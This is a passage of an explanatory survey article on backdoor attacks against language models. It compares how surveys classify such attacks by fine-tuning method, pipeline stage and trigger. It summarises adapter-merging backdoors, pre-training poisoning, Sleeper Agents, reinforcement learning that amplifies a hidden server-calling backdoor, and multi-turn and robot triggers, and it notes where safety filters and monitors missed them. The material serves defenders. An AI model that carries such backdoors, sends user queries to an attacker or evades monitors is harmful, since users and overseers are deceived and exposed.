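A₁ and B₁ are the harmless adapter, and A₂ and B₂ the malicious one. Multiplying out (A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) gives the adapters' separate effects, A₁B₁ and A₂B₂, plus two terms nobody trained, A₁B₂ and A₂B₁. These extra terms could have spoiled both abilities, but they did little damage. The score on a mathematics test fell from 30.2% to 29.9%, while the share of answers about OpenAI that contained the payload, a mention of Amazon, rose from 0 to 90%. Merging weakened a second backdoor more, one that made answers about Joe Biden negative. On a scale where 100 is fully positive, the score for those answers fell from 76 to 51,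 compared with 32 when the attacker trained the backdoor directly into the mathematics adapter.

The merge involves no training, but it changes the model's weights, and somebody trained both adapters beforehand. It is therefore reasonable for the survey to file the attack under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but that category omits what is useful to a defender, that the backdoor arrived in an adapter.

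Knowing the fine-tuning method can help a defender choose a repair. Liu and colleagues removed one part of an infected adapter at a time and found that the backdoor was mostly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Without that part of the adapter, the Amazon rate fell from 92.5% to 35%, and the mathematics score held up. They also tried merging in a defensive adapter, trained on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger. This cut the rate only to 75%, or somewhat lower with twice the data, and the defender must know the trigger.

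Attackers can use the same finding. In *LoRATK*, a later version of the work, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained the backdoor in the feed-forward layers alone and merged it with many task adapters. They also designed a variant to evade a defence aimed at this attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a re-test in which the task adapter changed only the attention layers, so the two adapters didn't overlap. Qwen-4B-Inst refused 98–99% of harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% after it. The re-test on Llama-3B-Inst is uninformative because that model refused only 0–2% before the merge.

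### Does the victim's training remove the backdoor?

An earlier experiment led by Shuai Zhao, the survey's lead author, suggests that the distinction between full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning matters for defence. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in several models and then fine-tuned them on clean film reviews, as a victim would. In one test on LLaMA, with the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger, the attack success rate was 14.19% after full-parameter fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA, prompt-tuning or P-tuning.

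One proposed explanation is that full fine-tuning overwrites old associations (catastrophic forgetting), while parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes too little to do so. If that were generally true, a defender could remove a backdoor by fine-tuning every weight on clean data.

The same experiments included counterexamples. In the LLaMA test, the attacker and victim had used different reviews. When both used the same dataset, the sentence trigger still worked 99.67% of the time after full training. In BERT, the rare-word trigger "mn" still worked 77.63% of the time after full training, even though the attacker and victim had used different data.

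Later results weaken the case further. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports tests of three models and two triggers on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical. After full training, the attack success rate was above 98% in all six combinations. On customer reviews, the sentence trigger in LLaMA still had a success rate of 90.23%.

Luong and Chen also dispute the explanation. They argue that an adapter can override a backdoor if its effect is strong enough and in the right direction. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that the correct answer wins on a triggered input once the multiplier on the adapter's contribution exceeds

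s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre is the largest effect the original matrix can have on an input of fixed size, and σ_Δ is the same quantity for the adapter. ρ_bd is the backdoor's push towards the attacker's answer, and ρ_eff is the adapter's push towards the correct answer, minus how much the trigger can disturb it.

With invented values of 20 for σ_pre, 0.5 for σ_Δ, 0.5 for ρ_bd and 0.25 for ρ_eff, the threshold is 2 × 40 = 80, while a common setting multiplies the adapter by only 2. The rank isn't in the formula, so in this simple model a low rank does not by itself protect the backdoor. Raising the multiplier after training is a crude remedy, because a value of 128 also reduced clean accuracy in the paper's test.

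RoRA, a modified version of LoRA, makes three changes. During training, it randomly switches off some of the original weights, which forces the adapter to learn more of the task. It also discourages the adapter from following the directions in which the original matrix acts, since the backdoor may use them. After training, it scales up the adapter's effect to match the original matrix. On film reviews with LLaMA and the trigger "mn", RoRA left an attack success rate of 2.31%, compared with 33.66% after full training and 100% after ordinary LoRA, so a method that trains few weights can remove a backdoor better than one that trains them all. RoRA did much less well on CoLA with the sentence trigger, where 60% of attacks still worked on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa, a related model.

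The comparison reverses if the base model is clean and the victim's training data are poisoned. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BERT on standard classification tasks. LoRA resisted backdoors better than full training, by up to 30% on some datasets, though the two were about equal on CoLA. Lower ranks resisted better than higher ones. The paper's theoretical explanation is that a low-rank update leaves less room for the model to learn the trigger separately from the ordinary task. LoRA did worse, however, when the attacker gave random examples the wrong labels to lower the model's accuracy.

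A company that trusts its base model but not its data has some reason to choose LoRA at a low rank. Ordinary LoRA is a poor choice if the company trusts only the data. The label "parameter-efficient" covers both situations because it doesn't specify what the attacker tampered with.

Zhao and colleagues' 2024 work also includes a defence that applies however the victim trained the model. The defender makes a second copy of the suspect model and fine-tunes it on clean reviews with randomly assigned labels. The copy's confidence on ordinary reviews falls to about 50%, but a trigger still pushes it close to 100%. While the main model is in use, the defender rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 70% worked best. With BERT and the trigger "mn", this reduced attack success from 99.70% to 7.92% after LoRA training, and from 77.63% to 4.65% after full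 training. The defence was weaker against triggers based on sentence structure.

### How strong are the attacks in each category?

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of attacks sorted by fine-tuning method. It covers more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 language models. Seven of the attacks use parameter-efficient fine-tuning and five use no fine-tuning. The benchmark leaves out pre-training attacks on the assumption that attackers rarely have the necessary access. That assumption fits poorly with the evidence that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training.

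Parameter-efficient and training-free attacks have heavily overlapping success rates on classification tasks, though the averages may favour the conclusion that parameter-efficient attacks consistently do better. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat had to sort news articles into four topics. A training-free attack that puts a malicious instruction in the prompt succeeded on 97.6% of the articles containing the trigger, while the parameter-efficient version of BadNets succeeded on 27.4%. A model with no backdoor would reach about 25% if the articles were spread evenly over the topics, so the BadNets attack had hardly worked. A defender who knew only an attack's category could easily misjudge its danger.

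For question answering and reasoning, the benchmark's main results cover only training-free attacks. PoisonedRAG, which plants false documents for a search component to retrieve, succeeded at least 90% of the time on every model tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, whose weights outsiders can't alter. With GPT-4o on a set of yes-or-no questions, BadChain's false reasoning step appeared in every triggered answer, while accuracy without the trigger fell only from 83.0% to 82.5%. On school mathematics problems, the step appeared in 80% of triggered answers, but any routine test would have exposed the attack, because poisoning all the worked examples in the prompt cut accuracy without the trigger from 72.5% to 4.6%.

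Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark lacks robust support for defences. Its results therefore compare how well attacks work on undefended models and don't show that different categories need different defences.

### What the categories predict

A defender learns little from whether an attack uses full or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A developer who has the poisoned data can screen it whichever weights the training will update. Trigger searches such as Microsoft's scanner run on the finished model.

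The repair for adapters that Antipov describes works only if the defender can separate the added weights from the rest. An attacker can train an adapter, add AB to W and release only the complete model. The fine-tuning method is the same, but the defender no longer has a separate adapter to delete. A defender with a clean copy of the original model could subtract its weights to recover the change, which would again have a rank of at most 8 in each matrix, apart from rounding. The defender's options therefore depend more on what they received and what they can compare it with than on how the attacker trained it.

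Sorting attacks by whether they change the model's weights is much more useful than sorting them by fine-tuning method. Inspecting or repairing the weights doesn't help against an attack that leaves them unchanged, so the defender should screen the context instead. Context screening helps little when the backdoor is in the weights. Input filters and output monitors can work in both cases, depending on the trigger and payload.

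Some backdoors are in the software that runs the model, rather than in the weights or the text. Zhao and colleagues' category of attacks without fine-tuning includes one by Wang and Shu that adds numbers to the model's activations while it runs, so the weight files and the prompt can both be clean. Chat-template backdoors are another example. A defender who has ruled out the weights and the text therefore still needs to check the software.

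Zhao and colleagues sort defences by whether they detect poisoned samples or modify the model, not by the survey's attack categories. They call for more work on checking instructions and worked examples.

Sorting by fine-tuning method shows what resources an attack requires, which helps a defender judge how many potential attackers there are, at least for attacks where the attacker does the training. Someone who couldn't retrain a large model may be able to train an adapter, and someone who couldn't train an adapter may still be able to write a malicious prompt.

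Sorting by fine-tuning method also draws attention to shared adapters, which reach users by a different route from complete models. On May 8, 2025, Liu and colleagues counted 1,909 adapters for one version of Llama-2 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and 96% of them were LoRAs. They argue that few people would download an unknown person's complete language model when well-known companies offer good ones, but many will try a small adapter advertised as improving a particular skill. An attacker can train one backdoor and merge it into adapters for many skills.

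That strategy requires the advertised skill to work. *JailbreakLoRA* describes this as difficult for attackers, because training for the attack and several useful tasks at once can make them interfere with each other. The mathematics adapter shows that a backdoor and a single skill can coexist. The backdoor also kept much of its effect when a user combined the adapter with a clean coding adapter, and Amazon appeared in 80% of the relevant answers. People often run such adapters on their own computers, where no provider monitors the output.

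## What does sorting by pipeline stage tell a defender?

Several surveys sort backdoor attacks by the pipeline stage at which the backdoor entered. Most of them have an obvious category for poisoned pre-training text, an attack that doesn't fit a classification by fine-tuning method. The stage can also indicate who supplied the poisoned material and who had a chance to check it.

### How finely the surveys divide the pipeline

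*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) makes the simplest division, between training-time and inference-time attacks. Training-time attacks require access to the training process or its data and produce a backdoored model. Inference-time attacks work on a clean model, for example through false documents that a search component retrieves. The survey divides training-time attacks into those on supervised fine-tuning and those on alignment (training on human preferences), and has no separate heading for pre-training.

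Zhou and colleagues use three stages: pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. Separating pre-training from fine-tuning matters to a company that downloads a base model, because the company can inspect its own fine-tuning data but usually not the pre-training data. The boundary isn't strict, though, because the survey's pre-training category includes attacks that fine-tune a pre-trained model on poisoned data. It also includes methods for finding effective triggers, although Zhou and colleagues note that attackers can use these at other stages.

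*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* covers only fine-tuning, and groups both attacks and defences by whether they intervene before, during or after it. A company could use the three phases as a schedule, first checking the base model and the data, then controlling the training, then testing the result.

Natanzi and Tang divide the pipeline into eight stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. Their survey covers many vulnerabilities besides backdoors, which partly explains why it has so many stages. The table shows where the definitions in three of the surveys would put five kinds of attack.

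| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Natanzi and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| False web pages in the pre-training corpus | Training time | Pre-training | Data collection |
| Poisoned instruction examples | Training time (supervised fine-tuning) | Fine-tuning | Post-training alignment |
| False preference labels | Training time (alignment) | Fine-tuning | Post-training alignment |
| Altered chat template | No clear place | No clear place | Packaging and supply chain |
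| False documents for retrieval | Inference time | Inference | Retrieval and memory |

Packaging is the most useful of the extra stages for classifying backdoors. It covers altered tokenizers and chat templates, as well as defences that make sense only at that stage. For example, a developer can digitally sign a model's files so that customers can tell whether anybody has changed them since. A signature wouldn't help against false web pages in the training data, because the developer would unknowingly sign a model that already had the backdoor.

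Natanzi and Tang's eight stages are coarser in one respect than Liu and colleagues' two, because Natanzi and Tang put instruction data and preference data under one heading, while Liu and colleagues separate them. The extra stages also don't settle every case, since the surveys disagree about where to put direct edits to a model's weights, such as the change to fewer than ten neurons in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

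### Who had access, and who could have checked

Natanzi and Tang argue that the stages are security boundaries as well as steps in time. If a backdoor entered through preference data, the developer can suspect the people who compared the answers and review their comparisons. If it entered through a retrieved document, the application's builder can look for the document, but the model's developer probably can't.

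A developer who knows the stage can also estimate how much work to repeat. The largest model in Hu and colleagues' experiment took 4.5 days to pre-train on 16 processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about 100 processor-hours. If a backdoor entered during fine-tuning, a developer who has kept a copy from each stage can return to the pre-trained copy and redo those 100 processor-hours of training with better data. If it entered during pre-training, every copy saved from the end of pre-training onwards is suspect, and the developer has to start again.

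There is some direct evidence that the stage matters for defence. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports experiments in which a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A defence's success also depended on the model's architecture and the state of its safety training, so a defender who knew only the stage could still choose the wrong defence.

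The link between an attack's stage and the attacker's access is weaker than the surveys suggest. Zhou and colleagues write that attacks on pre-training typically assume some inside access to the training process and its data. But Hu and colleagues' attacker had no such access and didn't know the model's architecture, tokenizer, conversation format or other training data. The attacker could only place documents where a web crawl might collect them.

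*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that such an outsider needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the corpus, so the attack does not get steadily harder as training corpora grow. The same 250 documents worked against the larger models even though those models had trained on far more clean text.

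The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple denial-of-service payload. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents for their more demanding malicious command, in five training runs across all three of their model sizes. None of the five models produced the command after the later training. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a trigger of odd punctuation, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 50,000 documents, it did so for 0.8%. Each percentage comes from one training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate with more documents to chance. A developer shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor, or that an outsider needs to control a noticeable share of the web.

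At later stages, the stage label does not always show how the poison arrived. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of attacks on the post-training of coding agents, describes poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Both can lead to an agent running an attacker's code. A developer can read a dataset before using it, but has to inspect a checkpoint's weights or test the model's behaviour.

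*Malice in Agentland* (2025) adds a third carrier. Developers often let an agent work on tasks, record what it does and train on the records. An attacker who controls part of the agent's environment, such as a web page it visits, can influence those records without access to the developer's systems. Because the developer collected the data itself, a defender who screens only outside data would miss the poison.

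### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Classifying a backdoor by the stage where it enters would be enough if later stages left it unchanged, and would hardly matter if they removed it. For some time the main question was whether safety training would remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models, using triggers such as the current year, and then gave the models safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. Microsoft cites the result as a reason to develop new defences.

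In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers fully controlled the training that planted the backdoors. Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor from poisoned web text would also last through later training. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning on command-line and general tasks, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

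The table gives the final success rates, averaged over three training runs. The "any of 32" columns use the paper's 32-attempt measure, and the "single" columns give the share of all attempts that produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Folder path, any of 32 | Folder path, single | Odd punctuation, any of 32 | Odd punctuation, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
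| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The much-quoted 92% success rate therefore falls to about 51% for somebody who meets the trigger once. That is still very high for a command that hands over the user's machine. The prompts also weren't equally dangerous. If each had a 50.9% chance on every attempt, practically all would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, but about 7% never did.

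Larger models were more vulnerable on average with either trigger, but individual runs varied a lot. With the folder path trigger, the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. The experiment stops at 4 billion parameters, so the trend is a reason for concern about much larger models but doesn't measure their risk.

The variation between runs also affects when a defender could have noticed the backdoor. At the end of pre-training, the largest model with the folder path averaged 30.2% on the 32-attempt measure, but its three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. A test at that point with the right trigger would easily have exposed the backdoor in one model and could have missed it in another. After supervised fine-tuning, all three runs were between 84% and 98%.

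A defender could not have found the backdoor at any stage by testing the models' ordinary abilities. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the trained agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitates a conversation in which the trigger appears and the assistant replies with the command. The other states the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change. With the folder path and the largest model, the imitation conversations scored 3.2% on the 32-attempt measure, and the prose scored 92.7%. This may be because later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned way of replying more easily than a learned fact.

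This result weakens the case for screening at the entry stage. A developer could search web text for conversation markup, but that would catch the weak version of the attack and miss the strong one.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the largest model's folder-path rate and lowered its punctuation rate only from 13.8% to 10.5%. We would expect this if the trigger rarely appeared in the training tasks, because reinforcement learning can discourage only what a model does during training, and these models almost never produced the command without the trigger.

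### Clean training can strengthen a backdoor

The outcome is very different when the payload helps the model earn rewards. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The poisoned examples taught each model to send the user's question to a server the attacker controlled and to use the server's reply in its answer. The researchers started from versions that did this for 0–0.2% of questions, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with clean questions and an honest reward.

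They used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes several answers, and a program gives each one a reward r, here for being correct. An answer's advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a hard question four times. It gets three answers wrong on its own and the fourth right by calling the server. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the answer that used the server has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training therefore makes the model more likely to call the server. On an easy question, all four answers would be correct and all the advantages would be zero.

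This also explains why the backdoor can stay rare for a while and then grow suddenly. In the Qwen experiments, each training step used 16 questions with four answers each, for a total of 64. At a call rate of 0.2%, the model would call the server about once in eight steps. Each rewarded call makes further calls more likely, which gives training more calls to reinforce.

In the experiment without a trigger, Qwen never called the server on the training questions during the first 144 steps, but it did so almost every time by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5's call rate started to change at about step 40 and reached about 98%. In three further runs with Haiku, the final rate was between 40% and 65%, so the effect is repeatable, though its size varies.

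On questions from two unrelated datasets, the rates were lower, at about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku. Lai and colleagues give a range of 13–30% for such questions, but the 30% comes from another version of the attack, in which the trigger is a certain instruction for multiple-choice tests. In that version, Qwen never called the server without the trigger. Haiku called it about 73% of the time with the trigger and about 7% of the time without it, and a tester could find those untriggered calls by asking a few dozen ordinary questions.

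The paper's account of the mechanism is convincing, but one of its measurements is puzzling. It dates the growing advantage of server calls to around step 80, when Qwen supposedly wasn't making any. A separate run supports the account better. In that run, the share of correct answers rose from 44% to 97% while the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. A developer judging progress by accuracy, as is usual, would have thought the training was going very well.

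The amplification isn't automatic, since the same training failed to strengthen the backdoor in a second, less heavily poisoned version of Qwen. The conditions also favoured the attacker, whose server held the correct answers to all the training and test questions. The training environment had to allow internet connections, and the server had to be running throughout. Lai and colleagues expect that training wouldn't strengthen a behaviour unrelated to the reward and would weaken one that lowered the reward.

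Lai and colleagues then used the server to teach Qwen new behavior. Along with each correct answer, the server returned a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer and a request to copy the recommendation. The copied text became part of an answer that earned a reward, so training reinforced it too. On 103 printer questions that weren't in the training data, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers for which the model did not call the server. Without the initial poisoning, that share stayed at 2%.

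The model picked up its preference for one brand during reinforcement learning, even though the questions, the reward and the training software were all clean. This happened because an earlier backdoor let an outsider write part of the model's answers. A defender who files the attack under supervised fine-tuning misses that the preference entered later, while one who files it under reinforcement learning would search for the problem in clean data. This part of the attack failed on Haiku, which refused to copy the advertisement but remained vulnerable to the original attack and kept sending questions to the server.

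Ordinary safety filters were of little use. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, and none of the 13 involved the server. A second language model, instructed to look for unauthorised connections, flagged 22 answers and was right about one. We can't infer much from either result about more specific checks. Logging network connections, for example, would probably have revealed a model repeatedly contacting the same unknown address.

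Blocking outside connections during reinforcement learning would remove the reward for calling the server, so a control at one stage can stop the growth of a backdoor that entered at another. But a model that already called the server for 0.2% of questions would keep doing so, and a customer who later gave it more reinforcement learning with internet access could amplify the backdoor. A tester who asked the model 500 questions would have about a 37% chance of seeing no calls.

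### What the stage label predicts

If the label is correct, a defender knows the earliest material somebody could have screened and the last saved copy of the model that should be free of the backdoor. Both are very useful to the developer who ran the training, but a customer with only the finished model can't use either.

An attack's stage label is a poor guide to which defence will work now. Liu and colleagues divide both attacks and defences into training-time and inference-time groups, but a defence in one group can target an attack in the other. ONION, which deletes odd words from a query, is an inference-time defence against backdoors that entered during training. Another inference-time defence in the survey puts clean worked examples before the user's question to steer a poisoned model back to normal behaviour. The training-time defences include retraining a suspect model on clean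 data, which happens long after the attack.

The table sets the entry stage beside the later moments of growth and activation for four attacks, with a check that suits each.

| Attack | Entered | Grew or emerged | Activated | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' folder path | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | In use, by the victim's own files | Approve commands before the agent runs them |
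| Lai and colleagues' server calls | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | During reinforcement learning and in use | Log or block network connections |
| Lai and colleagues' brand preference | Reinforcement learning, through the server | Reinforcement learning | In use, by questions about printers | Compare answers before and after training |
| BadChain | Inference | No growth | Inference | Read the worked examples |

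For three of the four, the suggested check doesn't screen data from the stage where the attack began. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, avoids some of the difficulty by recording separately how an attack arrives, where it enters and what activates it. It treats the supply chain as a way for an attack to arrive rather than a kind of attack.

A defender may need to run an experiment to find the stage where a backdoor entered. Testing a model after each stage shows when the backdoor becomes visible. In Lai and colleagues' case, this would have led a defender to wrongly blame reinforcement learning on clean data. It is better to repeat the suspect stage starting from a model known to be clean. Hu and colleagues put unpoisoned models through the same later training, and none produced the malicious command, so the later data could not have been the source. Repeating that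 training takes about 100 processor-hours for the largest model, provided the developer has a clean model to start from.

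## What does sorting by trigger tell a defender?

The triggers described so far include a rare word, a film title, odd punctuation and a folder path. These differences matter when filtering queries, because a filter that deletes odd words can remove "cf" but has nothing to remove from a sentence that only sounds old-fashioned. However, surveys use "trigger type" for two properties, form and carrier. A trigger's form is what it consists of, such as a word or a writing style. Its carrier is the part of the model's input that contains it, such as the user's query or the system prompt.

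### The forms a trigger can take

The first five rows of the table alter the sentence "The film is slow and lifeless."

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Character | A Cyrillic "о" in place of the identical-looking Latin "o" in "slow" |
| Word | The film cf is slow and lifeless. |
| Sentence | The film is slow and lifeless. I watched this 3D movie. |
| Syntax | When you watch it, the film is slow and lifeless. |
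| Style | Lo, the film is slow, and there is no life in it. |
| Meaning | Any review of a spy film, however the reviewer words it |
| Several turns | One phrase in the user's first message and another in the second |
| Image | A yellow CD in view of a robot's camera |

A syntactic trigger is a grammatical structure, in this case a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. Any sentence with that structure activates the backdoor. The line about a 3D movie is a stock example. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows it alongside biblical and legal rewrites of a question about databases. The legal version begins "It is requested to specify the data structure", which is stiff but unlikely to alarm anyone.

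Papers don't name the forms of trigger consistently. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts semantic triggers, which depend on meaning, with "syntactic" ones. Its syntactic attacks include one that scatters several key words across the prompt and activates the backdoor only when all are present. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* uses "syntactic" to refer to sentence structure. A filter suited to one kind of "syntactic" trigger could easily miss the other.

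How noticeable a trigger's form seems depends on whether people or automated measurements judge it. The same survey describes a study in which 180 people rated text with style triggers as more fluent, and better at preserving the original meaning, than text with word triggers. The survey's automated measurements gave word triggers the better result. On a scale where 100 means identical in meaning, Kurita and colleagues' "cf" attack scored 93 and an early style attack scored 59. But a defender has only the altered text and can't compare it with the original. Wei and colleagues now use a language model to rewrite the text, which keeps it closer to natural prose.

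### Yang and colleagues' carriers

Yang and colleagues classify attacks as input-triggered, prompt-triggered, instruction-triggered or demonstration-triggered (demonstrations are the worked examples in a prompt). If these categories described only where the trigger appears, a defender could use them to decide which text to check. That would help because a filter that examines only the user's query can't find a trigger in the system prompt.

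However, the survey defines its axis in two ways. Its introduction sorts attacks by the data the attacker manipulated, and its main section sorts them by the data that triggers the backdoor. BadChain is demonstration-triggered under the first definition, because the attacker manipulates the worked examples, but input-triggered under the second, because the trigger is a phrase in the query.

The trigger categories also include the stage of the training pipeline. Yang and colleagues describe input-triggered attacks as ones that usually poison the training data during pre-training, and instruction-triggered attacks as ones that exploit fine-tuning. Suppose an attacker poisons an instruction-tuning dataset so that "cf" in a user's query activates the backdoor. The trigger is in the input, but the poison entered during fine-tuning, which doesn't match the survey's description of input-triggered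 attacks. Some of the survey's own examples don't match either. It lists a style attack as input-triggered, but that attack poisons labelled reviews for a classifier, and developers normally use such data for fine-tuning.

The prompt-triggered category mixes attacks that call for different defences. In some, the attacker trains a model to react to a particular prompt, which puts a hidden rule in the weights. In another, users type text that makes GPT-3 abandon or reveal its instructions. Most authors would call this prompt injection rather than a backdoor. It requires no training or hidden rule, so inspecting GPT-3's weights would not detect it.

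Recording only where the trigger appears would avoid these problems. It would also cover places that the four categories leave out, such as the file paths in Hu and colleagues' attack.

### Which defences handle which forms?

The most detailed comparison of trigger forms and defences is a table in the fifth version (2024) of *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*. Of the 35 defences it covers, the table marks 34 as able to handle word triggers, 27 sentence triggers, 15 syntactic triggers and only 7 style triggers.

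| Family | Defences | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering queries | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleaning the training set | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Repairing the model | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Diagnosing the model | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Many filters look for individual words that stand out, but a style trigger may not contain any. The only filter marked for style triggers is the defence by Shuai Zhao's team that uses a second copy of the model. It examines how the model reacts to the input rather than how the input is worded, so the defender needs the model's weights.

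Some methods for cleaning a training set also don't rely on the wording of the examples. One groups the training examples by the model's internal representation of them and keeps only the largest group. Poisoned examples tend to form a small group of their own, whether the trigger is the word "cf" or a biblical tone.

The marks are a rough guide at best. Of the 28 defences without a mark for style, the table lists 24 as unable to handle it and 4 as untested. The marks seem to reflect what each defence's original paper examined, and only two of the 35 entries include large language models among their targets.

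The table also reports measured results, but only for the trigger "cf" in a model where the attack initially succeeded 100% of the time. The table marks ONION, which deletes words that make a text less natural, as able to handle word triggers, but it reduced the success rate only to 63.66%. Translating queries into another language and back has the same mark, but it reduced the rate only to 78.63% and lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Mixing and shuffling training examples, the only defence without that mark, reduced the rate to 10.08%.

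At least one of the measurements may not come from a new test. The 7.92% given for the defence by Zhao's team is identical to the figure they had already published for BERT and a different rare word, "mn". This makes the table poor evidence of which defence works best, though it is still good evidence that researchers have neglected style triggers.

### Newer tests, including generative models

In more recent tests, subtle triggers have often, though not always, been harder to stop. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents a method that uses known backdoors to help remove unknown ones. After its use, a word trigger still worked 7.50% of the time and a syntactic trigger 23.07%. With a different defence, applied while the model is in use, the rates were 10.25% and 41.15%. The word trigger was tested on film reviews and the syntactic one on harmful requests, so part of the difference may come from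 the task.

*BadLLM-TG* (2026) reports a different order for a defence in which a language model generates triggers. After the defence, attacks still succeeded 7.78% of the time with a sentence trigger, 11.25% with style, 18.51% with a word and 29.14% with syntax. The paper suggests that sentence triggers are easier to counter because part of the sentence can be enough to activate the backdoor, so the defence doesn't have to learn all of it. The same property should make sentence triggers harder to block with a filter that deletes only some of the words.

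The length of the prompt can matter as much as the form of the trigger. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tests defences on models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89% of the time on average. On a benchmark with short prompts, the best existing defence was ONION, which reduced the success rate to 11.90%. On another benchmark, the best was paraphrasing the prompt, which reduced it to 23.93%.

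Paraphrasing failed in two ways. GPT-5, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes copied an odd trigger word into the new version. It could also replace the trigger "security" with "secure" or "safe", which didn't help if the backdoor also reacted to similar words.

Wei and colleagues report that their style-trigger attack on generative models easily gets past filters that look for surprising text. They used an additional disguise to evade scanners that search for the payload. We would expect this if changing the trigger's form mainly affects defences that look for the trigger.

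### Triggers outside the user's text

Several attacks from 2026 use triggers that a filter on the user's query can't remove, because the user never types them.

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the trigger is the word "dormant" in one of the model's earlier answers. The attacker first asks an innocent question that is likely to produce the word, perhaps about volcanoes, then makes a harmful request, and the model complies. The published success rates count only conversations in which "dormant" appeared. For Gemma with 5% of the training data poisoned, the word appeared after 22% of the opening questions, and the attack then worked every time. According to the paper, better opening questions can raise that 22% to nearly 100%.

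Input filters do little against this attack, but an output monitor can look for harmful answers without knowing the trigger. According to the paper, the attack requires more than one turn, so an application can also send a sensitive request without the earlier conversation. A developer who has the fine-tuning data could count words in the assistant's earlier answers. In the poisoned examples, harmful requests get a helpful reply after an answer containing "dormant" and a refusal after a matching answer without it, so the word should stand out.

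#### A robot's past actions

In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) use a robot's own movements as the trigger. A language model steers a four-legged robot towards an exit and keeps a list of its recent actions. The attacker supplies the controller and adds a rule to its system prompt that the robot must stop if the list contains a clockwise turn, a step to the right and a step to the left. In simulation, the attack kept the robot from leaving the room in 269 of 270 trials. In the remaining trial, the robot got out before the researchers introduced the trigger.

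The researchers inserted the three movements into the list by hand, so the trials don't show how often a working robot would produce them. Without the trigger, the robot escaped in 8 to 10 of every 10 trials, but they had no clean controller for comparison, so we don't know whether it would have done better without the extra rule.

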